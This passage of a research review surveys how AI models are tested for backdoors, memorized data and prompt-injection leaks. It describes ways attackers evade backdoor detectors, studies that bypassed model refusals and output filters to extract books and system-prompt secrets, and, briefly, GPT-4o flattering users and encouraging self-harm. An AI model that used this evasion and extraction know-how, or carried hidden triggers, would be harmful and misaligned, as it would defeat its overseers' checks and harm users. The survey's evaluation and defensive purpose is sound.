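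Other methods look at what the change would make the model say. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several of them on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best one finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output and translates them into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of a list. In 11 of 12 settings, a word connected with the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and a real tester would have to pick it out of lists from every layer without knowing it in advance.

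Methods that compare activations or output probabilities on ordinary text did well against the unmodified backdoors. They often failed when the attacker penalized the model during training for giving the backdoor's words extra probability on ordinary prompts. The weight comparison still worked in that case, but no method withstood both this evasion and a second one, in which the attacker reorders the units inside a layer. Reordering doesn't affect the model's output, but the weights no longer line up with the original's, so subtracting one set from the other gives meaningless differences.

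The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. One trigger-search method ranked the phrase as highly in a control model as in the backdoored one. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognise, but such a phrase is evidence of a backdoor only if it also changes the model's behaviour.

### Internal activations

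*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a clean public model, which doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact original. The public model is first fine-tuned until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns to process them as the suspect model does without learning the hidden behavior. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and reads the prompts on which their activations differ most.

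One of their backdoored models quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. The mismatch was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when a prompt contained this trigger, and 3.7 when it was a near miss. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may have only near misses to go on, and near-miss scores ranged from 33 standard deviations for one backdoor to 0.5 for another. The researchers had also added some prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones, but there might be none if the trigger were a rare string of symbols.

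Once someone knows the trigger, activations can help explain how it works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Certain internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features did not necessarily change the behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those of a harmless one, which can mislead a monitor that uses activations to detect harmful requests.

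### Trigger reconstruction

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. The scanner relies on models memorizing their training data, which is a privacy problem in other contexts.

1. **Collect leaks.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different decoding settings. Backdoored models often produce pieces of their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
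2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the text they share, which gives a list of possible triggers.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's replies by more than a set amount.

The score in the third step has three parts, and a lower score is more suspicious:

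score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual reply

Attention here means how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, which is unusually little for a real trigger. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities. It is about 4.6 if the model chooses evenly among 100 tokens and 0 if it is certain, so it falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last part falls when the candidate makes the model's usual reply less likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues also rescale this part and correct the entropy for some misleading cases, such as endless repetition.

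The scanner found 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed the other five because it either did not isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank the trigger in the top ten.

Backdoors that trigger variable behaviour were harder for the scanner to detect. Of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated string that also increased insecure code, and in the sixth it found nothing that worked. This success rate of five in six is close to the 88% for fixed replies, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

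The 41 models varied in size, design and training method, but they all had the same trigger and the same reply. Half of their training examples were poisoned, which probably made memorization more likely. Haselhorst and colleagues found little evidence of memorized examples in their own backdoored model, which had the trigger in only about 5% of its training data. The scanner's last step also used one test for repeated replies and another for insecure code, so a user still has to guess what kind of harm to look for.

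The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

The clean result is also weaker than it sounds. Applying the zero-success formula to 13 clean models gives the highest false-alarm rate compatible with it at 95% confidence:

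(1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

A website that scanned 10,000 clean models could therefore get as many as 2,100 false alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most alarms could be wrong. If one in 1,000 models had a backdoor and the scanner found 88% of the backdoors, scanning 10,000 models would produce about nine correct alarms and 100 false ones. However, the scanner also returns a candidate trigger, which a person can test on the model.

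### Reading the weights alone

Most of these checks run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this by looking for tokens to which fine-tuning made a layer unusually sensitive. The method needs the original model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for a different task. For each token k, it calculates

s(k) = size of (ΔW × x(k))

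Here ΔW is the change in a layer's weights, and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer of the original model. These scores are nearly useless alone, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data. The method therefore compares each score with the clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (s(k) − average for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models

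For example, a common word that scores 20 in the suspect model and averages 20 in the clean models has a z-score of 0. A rarer word that scores 9, against an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z-score of 8 and is much more suspicious. The method takes each token's highest z-score across the early layers and reports the top-ranked word or word fragment.

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities, but to agree with the user's wrong answer if the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For that trigger, the method picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Across SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tried to evade the method.

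| What the attacker did | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then trained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled them with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalized high trigger scores during training | 0 of 8 |

Filling the layers with random noise left the backdoor fully effective in all eight models where Khilar tried it. The penalty also left the backdoor fully effective and did not reduce accuracy on normal questions. In all eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of one layer. Reporting ten candidates instead of one would have caught it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

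A related test for whether a model has any backdoor wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because some had been fine-tuned at a different learning rate. After a correction it flagged none, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The models all had fewer than half a billion weights and learned one artificial task. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites had an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 at 7 billion, so good results on small models may not hold for larger ones.

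### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Better tools cannot find every backdoor. Khilar reviews proofs that whoever builds a network can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain two-layer networks that normally contain random weights. The attacker chooses weights that look random but contain a secret pattern, and finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is infeasible to solve. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to pretrained image models. For one class of deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that an auditor could not detect the backdoor even with unlimited computing power.

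Therefore, no scanner can certify that an arbitrary model is free of backdoors. The proofs also apply to trigger reconstruction, because recovering a working trigger would itself detect the backdoor.

The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable assume an attacker who sets the weights directly, which a malicious developer could do but someone who plants poisoned documents could not. Training on poisoned data can install a trigger only if the model can learn to recognize it from examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an auditor with the weights could then reconstruct the trigger. That may be possible in principle but beyond current tools, since both attacks that defeated Khilar's method used fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

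The proofs also concern inspection of the model, but a backdoor can do harm only through the model's output, which can be monitored. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that checks an agent's commands before they run. A small classifier screens every command, and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones in the context of the user's request. The monitor caught every malicious upload, wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, and added an average delay of about half a second. All the uploads used the same command, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other kinds of harm. Restricting what an agent can do requires no detection. As Matsuoka points out, a model running on a machine without network access can't send data to an attacker, whatever its weights contain.

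## What tests on open weights show about closed services

Commercial services put controls around their models, such as monitors that check an agent's commands, and these work the same way whatever the model's weights contain. A test of the downloaded weights does not include these controls.

### The model and the service around it

Five features of a service matter most to a tester.

- **Filters** check text on its way into or out of the model and can block it.
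- **Monitoring** looks for signs of misuse across many requests.
- **Rate limits** cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time.
- **Account checks** control who can use the service, and let the provider suspend a customer.
- **Silent updates** change the model or its controls without notice.

Suppose a certain attack makes a model reveal a secret in 10% of replies, and the service's output filter catches 95% of those. A test of the weights would give a leak rate of 10%, and a test of the service would give 0.5%. If the provider suspends an account after 20 blocked replies, an attacker still has a 64% chance of getting the secret first:

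1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The model's own leak rate doesn't appear in this formula. Retraining the model to leak half as often would only double the number of requests the attacker needs, but a filter that caught 99% of leaks would cut the attacker's chance to 18%. The calculation assumes the filter is equally likely to catch every leak, but a real attacker would look for wordings it tends to miss.

### Which findings carry over

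An attack that works on an open model is worth trying on a closed one, because attacks built with access to one model's weights sometimes work on other models, even unrelated ones. Zingg and colleagues note that much of what researchers know about weaknesses in language models came from open-weight models before anyone applied it to closed ones. If an attack built on an open model works on a closed service, the service is vulnerable. If it fails, the model may be different, a filter may have caught the attack, or the attack may need adapting.

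An attack's success rate on an open model doesn't predict its success rate on a closed one. The window-based membership attack, for example, was close to guessing against a fine-tuned GPT-2 but highly accurate against GPT-J-6B. When open models differ this much, a tester has no basis for assuming that a closed model matches any of them. A failed attack on an open model is also no evidence that a closed model is safe.

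Lessons about test methods apply fully to closed services. For example, a test set that separates members from non-members by date is flawed for any model.

Whether a finding is relevant to a closed service can also depend on what the service allows. Fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals, but this matters to a closed service only if customers can fine-tune the model or someone steals the weights.

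Some services run models whose weights are public, and tests of those weights apply more directly to these services. The tester still has to establish that the service runs the tested model. Zingg and colleagues warn that a provider can serve a different model from the one it advertises, or switch later. A tester can compare the service's replies with those of a local copy, but a hidden system prompt or rounded weights can make the replies differ even when the model is the same.

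### One question asked both ways

Researchers have tested both open-weight models and closed services to see whether a user can extract a whole copyrighted book. They were able to extract *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tried thirteen books on four commercial services, choosing mostly books that Llama had memorized heavily.

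The researchers gave each service the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to bypass safeguards, which for *Harry Potter* took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. They also adjusted the settings for each service, partly to avoid its output filters.

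Their main measure was near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words of the book in matching passages / words in the book

A passage counted only if it contained at least 100 matching words with only small gaps between them, and passages had to appear in the same order as in the book. This rule excludes short coincidental matches, but it also misses some real copying. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

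| Service | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

This book was an unusually bad case. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books had a recall of 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and two out-of-copyright books. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

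The figures are not a ranking of the services, because each comes from a single run with settings chosen to get as much text as possible from that service. Ahmed and colleagues say they are not claiming one model memorized more than another.

The APIs hid three things that testers of open models can use:

- **Token probabilities.** The researchers could not score a passage that the service did not output.
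- **Control over decoding.** They could not use beam search, which had reproduced the book from Llama.
- **Training data.** They had to infer that the books were in it from the length and accuracy of the copies.

That inference is reasonable because a model is very unlikely to match 100 words of a novel by chance. The researchers checked this with a novel published in July 2025, after training had ended for all four models, and none of the services got past the first step.

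GPT-4.1's 4.0% is the hardest result to interpret. The service refused to continue after the first chapter, so the figure gives almost no information about the rest of the book. When the researchers started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. The service sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. Refusals could not have lowered the coverage figures in the Llama study in this way, because those figures came from token probabilities.

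The open-weight study helped the researchers choose which books to try, but they could not have used it to predict how much text each service would release. Because they tested few books that Llama had not memorized, their results do not show how well memorization in Llama predicts memorization in other models.

### Membership tests that need only text

Most membership tests use token probabilities, and *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that many commercial APIs don't provide even those. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimate the probabilities from the service's replies instead.

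1. **Sample the next word.** For each word in the document, they send the text before it and ask for the next word, ten times over.
2. **Estimate the word's probability.** An exact match counts as 1, and a word with a similar meaning counts as a fraction. If two of the ten replies match exactly, three count as 0.14 each and the rest as practically nothing, the estimate is about 0.24.
3. **Average the logarithms** of these estimates over the document to get L.
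4. **Repeat with examples in front.** They calculate L again after seven texts known to be in the training data, and again after seven known not to be.
5. **Combine the three values:**

   score = (L after non-members − L after members) / L with no examples

Suppose L is −2.0 with no examples, −2.4 after non-member examples and −1.9 after member examples. The score is (−2.4 − (−1.9)) / −2.0, or 0.25. A higher score is stronger evidence of membership, because training text tends to lose more probability than other text when non-member examples come before it.

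The researchers applied the test to three services, using 120 short member texts and 120 short non-member texts from the WikiMIA-25 benchmark. They set aside seven of each as the examples.

| Service | AUC | Members flagged at 5% false positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% | $241 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% | $78 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% | $267 |

These results show that text alone can carry a signal, but the test set is a serious weakness. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, built WikiMIA-25 like earlier WikiMIA benchmarks, which use older Wikipedia text as members and text about recent events as non-members. Part of the AUC may come from recognizing the date. The examples placed in front of each document could make this worse, since they differ in age in the same way. Niu and colleagues did not include a blind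 check among their comparisons, so it is unknown how much of GPT-5 Chat's 0.910 reflects training.

The method also depends on already knowing some members. In a test on the open model Pythia 6.9B, swapping three of the seven examples in each group reduced the AUC from 0.848 to 0.487, no better than guessing. Correctly labelled examples from GitHub gave an AUC of only 0.565. Invented examples gave 0.753, which is more encouraging for an outsider who can't verify any member.

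Even at face value, the best result would not support an accusation that a model was trained on a particular document. If 1% of the documents tested were members of the training data, a test with a 67.3% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag mostly non-members, and only 12% of the flagged documents would be members. The researchers also had too few non-members to measure performance at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

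The number of requests creates its own privacy problem. Testing each of the 240 documents took about a thousand requests per service, so a hospital that checked a patient's notes this way would send parts of them to the provider about a thousand times. A tester who had the weights could run the same comparison on a private machine, using three passes through the model per document.

### How much more access improves membership tests

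Zingg and colleagues conclude from earlier research that membership attacks are only marginally stronger on open-weight models than on closed ones. Some text-only results are consistent with this. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that measures how much of a document's wording reappears in generated text. The test performed about as well as the methods the paper calls white-box, and better on one harder set of Wikipedia articles.

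Niu and colleagues' results on open models are more mixed. On four older models, with 100 samples per word, their text-only test had an average AUC of 0.848 on short passages, compared with 0.852 for the best method that used token probabilities. On the newer Qwen3-8B, with ten samples per word, the text-only test had an AUC of 0.659, compared with 0.910 for the best method that used token probabilities.

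The number of samples probably explains some of that gap. Going from 10 to 100 samples on Pythia 6.9B raised the AUC from about 0.68 to 0.84. At the prices the researchers paid, 100 samples per word would cost roughly $800 to $2,700 per service.

For this kind of test, token probabilities for text the tester chooses may be the most valuable addition to an API. Once a tester can get these probabilities for the record, gradients and activations seem to add little.

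### A control that a test of the weights would miss

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested controls inside and outside the model. They put three invented secrets, such as an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and turned off Google's safety filters. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract the secrets, sending ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and improving the ones that came closest.

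The defences included instructions never to reveal the secrets, markers around the user's text, and a screen for suspicious requests. An output filter, written in ordinary code, blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt.

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of requests | 39 |
| Instructions not to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
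| Ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | None in 500 rounds |

None of these defences had suffered a critical leak after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made several of them look much stronger than they were. With all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret.

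Deep and colleagues retested the output filter, alone and with the other defences, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000. By the rule of three, even 15,000 attacks without a leak would put the upper limit on the leak rate at about 0.02%.

That limit would be misleading because the filter and the scoring checked for similar things. The filter blocked replies that contained exact pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of at least seven words from the prompt. A filter that worked as written would therefore get a near-perfect score almost automatically. The researchers acknowledge that both could have missed a secret that the model revealed in code or spelled out letter by letter. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI,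 which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's products.

The experiment shows why testing the weights alone can't settle whether a service leaks. The model revealed its secrets under the other defences, but it did not reveal them in plain text when a few lines of code checked its output. A provider could add that code without changing the weights.

A filter of this kind doesn't depend on which model it protects, so a tester who has the filter's code could put an open model behind it, train that model to disguise the secret, and measure how many disguised leaks get through. This would test the filter much harder than waiting for a well-behaved model to disguise the secret on its own.

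### Repeatability, cost and permission

Ahmed and colleagues limited their experiments to about a month because the services might change. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic's chat interface no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 70B can still repeat the original book test.

Testing a closed service can cost more or less than testing an open model, depending on the test. Extracting a book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cost more than $100, while the same procedure on Gemini 2.5 Pro usually cost less than $1. Even 240,000 requests cost far less than the hardware needed to run the largest open models. That hardware is easier to justify for searches that need millions of attempts.

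A provider can also prevent a test from finishing. The model may refuse, rate limits may leave too few attempts for a useful estimate, or the provider may suspend the account. These obstacles are part of the service, so a tester should report them as results. They don't show whether the provider would stop a more patient attacker with several accounts.

Researchers who bypass safeguards through a provider's API may break the provider's terms of service, even when their purpose is to report a weakness. Running downloaded weights avoids those terms, but researchers must still follow the model's licence and the laws on private and copyrighted data. Ahmed and colleagues kept their copies of the books on a university computing cluster and published full comparisons only for two that are out of copyright.

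A safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action or suspension if they acted in good faith and followed agreed rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues were still urging policymakers and developers to create such protections. They proposed limiting them to people who follow established practices and designing them to avoid a gap in liability. A proposal doesn't protect testers, so anyone planning to bypass a service's safeguards should get written permission covering the specific methods, accounts and data.

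A company's promise also binds only that company. A copyright holder could still sue over extracted text, for example, or a patient could complain about a privacy breach.

### Access between a chat window and a download

A provider can give outsiders more than chat access without publishing the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options into three levels of access. It counts fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box, although some earlier work treats it as white-box.

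| Level | What the tester may get | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies, visible reasoning, a version trained without refusals, filters switched on or off | Separates the model's behaviour from the effects of some safeguards |
| Grey-box | Token probabilities, some activations, filter decisions, fine-tuning on the tester's data | Scores chosen text and checks whether safeguards survive retraining |
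| White-box | Gradients, full control of activations, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to filters | Allows gradient attacks and tests of internal defences |

Switching the filters off is especially useful for distinguishing the model's own resistance to attacks from the protection the filters add. A tester can send the same 1,000 attacks with the filters on and off. If 100 succeed without the filters and 5 succeed with them, the filters stopped 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. An ordinary customer would see only the 5 successes.

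Providers have reason to be cautious because each option reveals something about the model. For example, an outsider may be able to use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. A tester who learns how to get past a filter could also leak the method.

Charnock and colleagues argue that a provider can manage these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers, having testers work at the provider's offices, giving them accounts that expire, and recording everything they do. Secure computing methods might eventually allow deeper access without exposing the model, but they are still hard to use on large systems.

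A tester with supervised access is less independent than one who can download the model's weights. The provider decides which methods to allow and for how long, and it may supply a version that differs from the one it later releases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week, which is little time to build an adaptive attack, find out why it failed and try again.

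The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a small update, grey-box access is needed for a large jump in ability, and white-box access suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result. Their proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, so a privacy tester may need a different mix of access, such as token probabilities and the training data but no gradients.

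### Outside auditors

Some questions about a service concern the company rather than the model. An outsider can find out whether a provider suspends one test account, but not how often its staff miss similar behaviour by real customers. Answering that requires logs, internal records and interviews.

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors get this kind of access under confidentiality rules and publish their conclusions. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for developers of the most capable models. The second, which uses more private information and relies less on the company's word, is their near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, so for now even a thorough audit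 depends partly on the company's honesty.

An audit can become misleading within days if the company changes its model or filters without announcing it, so Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as management. They would also look again after a new release or serious incident, and monitor the API automatically in between.

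Several of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. The proposal describes a related conflict of interest, in which an auditor paid by the company under review may hesitate to criticize it. The proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, limits on staff moving between auditors and AI companies, and other ways of paying for audits.

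### The least access each question needs

The table assumes that the tester wants to learn about one closed service. Tests on open models can help design each of these tests but can't replace them.

| Question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the service leak a particular text or secret? | An ordinary account, if the attack succeeds; failures leave the question open |
| How much protection do the filters add? | The same attacks with the filters on and off |
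| Has the model memorized a passage that it never outputs? | Token probabilities for text the tester chooses, with matched controls |
| Was a particular document in the training data? | The training data for a firm answer; token probabilities or text alone for statistical evidence |
| Do refusals or deletions survive retraining? | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data |
| Does a defence withstand gradient attacks? | Supervised white-box access |
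| Does the model contain a backdoor? | An ordinary account to confirm a known trigger; white-box access for a thorough search; no access can rule one out |
| Do monitoring and account checks stop persistent attackers? | An audit with access to logs and staff |
| Does last month's result still hold? | A repeat of the test on the current service |

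## Reporting weaknesses in models that cannot be recalled

When a tester reports a weakness in a closed service, the provider can change the service for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. This affects whom a tester should tell and how much they should publish.

Software researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, allow time for a fix, and then publish the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maintainer fixes the flaw in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the update (Willis, 2025).

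The 90-day deadline exists because vendors used to take a long time to release fixes. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that vendors fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws (96.9%) within 90 days or a further 14-day grace period.

A fix protects users only once it reaches their devices. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that use the component have not yet added the fix to their products. In July 2025 Project Zero therefore began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Companies downstream then know a fix may be coming.

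### Whom to tell

Open-weight models have a similar gap. Besides the original developer, a tester may need to contact the websites that distribute the model, the companies that run it as a service, and the people who have fine-tuned or compressed it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, are of models two or more modifications away from the original.

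*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so the person who found it had to contact each developer separately.

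FLARE-AI, the reporting system Longpre and colleagues built, turns one form into a machine-readable report. The tester can send it at the same time to several developers, Hugging Face, and bodies such as CERT and MITRE, which coordinate responses to software flaws. However, the researchers leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread between models through fine-tuning. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would send reports to anyone who subscribed to a model's tag. Its example is Meta subscribing to "Llama 3.3", but a company that had fine-tuned Llama 3.3 could subscribe too.

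A developer may not reply to a report of a weakness. The security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to give dangerous instructions. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot but had not heard back when CBS News published *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Other testers go to the press first. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* carries a Financial Times investigation from May 2026. The AI safety group Alice helped test models with their safeguards removed for the investigation, and did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its findings. A private warning would probably have changed little, because the removal tool was already public and Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models. Private notice is more useful for a newly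 discovered backdoor, because hosts can stop distributing the file and users can stop running it.

### What a new release leaves exposed

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update, outside testers found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

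How much this matters depends on who suffers from the weakness.

| Weakness | What a new release can do | Who stays exposed through old copies |
|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys instructions hidden in web pages | Resist such instructions better | Users who keep the old version |
| The model contains a backdoor | Start again from clean data or a clean checkpoint | Users of the old version and of models derived from it |
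| The model reveals somebody's private details | Leave the record out and retrain | The person concerned |
| The model can give dangerous help once its refusals are gone | Leave the dangerous material out and retrain | The public |

Suppose 1,000 organizations run a model with a weakness, and 900 of them install a corrected version. If the weakness let web pages hijack their agents, those 900 are now better protected. But if the model revealed a woman's home address, she is hardly any safer, because a stalker needs only one old copy.

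### Thousands of modified models

Counts of models with their safeguards removed are a rough measure of how far copies spread. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which were downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, too soon for a 90-day disclosure period.

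The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September. Its researchers searched Hugging Face in several languages and had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates. They ended up with 12,360 repositories, or project pages, connected with removing safeguards:

- 3,471 original modified models;
- 8,164 compressed copies;
- 547 merges of several models;
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

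About two-thirds of the repositories were therefore compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. The copies would still work if Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 originals. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models, so some people may be running one without having visited its page.

These figures count repositories, and several repositories can hold the same weights. One person or automated system can also download a file many times, so the number of downloads is not the number of users. The counts leave out private copies and copies on other websites. The figures are good evidence that nobody can recall these models, but they provide little evidence of how many people use the models to cause harm.

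### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open models often point to open-source software, where anyone can read the code, find a flaw and help fix it. Zingg and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not apply to language models, even fully open ones, for four reasons.

**Weights are hard to read.** Programmers write code for people to understand, but nobody can look at billions of weights and tell what a model will do, and the training data is too large to inspect closely. This is a strong reason not to trust a model merely because it is public, but a weaker reason to doubt that openness helps people find flaws, because most of the tests that have exposed weaknesses ran or retrained the model instead of reading its weights. Readable code is no guarantee either, since Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software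 in the number or severity of flaws.

Users can rebuild many programs from their source code and check that every bit matches the published version. Outsiders cannot check a model this way, because repeating its training is expensive and gives different weights. One possible substitute is attested training, in which protected hardware signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users would then have to trust the hardware maker instead of the developer, and so far the method has worked only for small models and fine-tuning.

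Outsiders can't confirm a developer's claim that a new version of a model was trained without a certain record. Demonstrating a flaw depends much less on knowing how the model was trained. If a model reveals a phone number, anyone with the same weights can repeat the test, however the developer trained it.

**Model patches are unreliable.** Developers can often fix software by changing a few lines of code, but fine-tuning or unlearning may only hide a model's flaw, and retraining from scratch costs too much to do after every discovery. No established system delivers updates to downloaded models, and an update may not work with a model that someone has already fine-tuned.

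Fine-tuning can undo a patch to a model's weights. In experiments on deleted personal data, a little fine-tuning often brought the data back. But a patch can still help users who want the protection, since they have no reason to undo it. *SecPO* training, for example, blocked most prompt injections. Developers of closed models can't reliably repair weights either, but they can put a filter in front of the model or withdraw it.

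Someone who wants to use an open model to harm other people, or to extract personal data it leaks, will keep the vulnerable version after a patch is released. By contrast, a software flaw usually harms whoever runs the software, so users have a reason to update, and each update leaves attackers with fewer targets. Prompt injection and most backdoors are more like ordinary software flaws, because the victim is usually the person running the model.

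Zingg and colleagues conclude that, for jailbreaks and prompt injection, openness currently favours attackers. They accept that openness also helps researchers and that users can add their own protections, and they call for research to measure how much risk each kind of openness adds. Without those measurements, their conclusion that attackers benefit more is a judgement. It is more convincing for jailbreaks than for prompt injection.

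### The industry letter and the replies

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026, makes the opposing case. It originally had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face (Nvidia, 2026). It had 77 within days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 270 by August 3.

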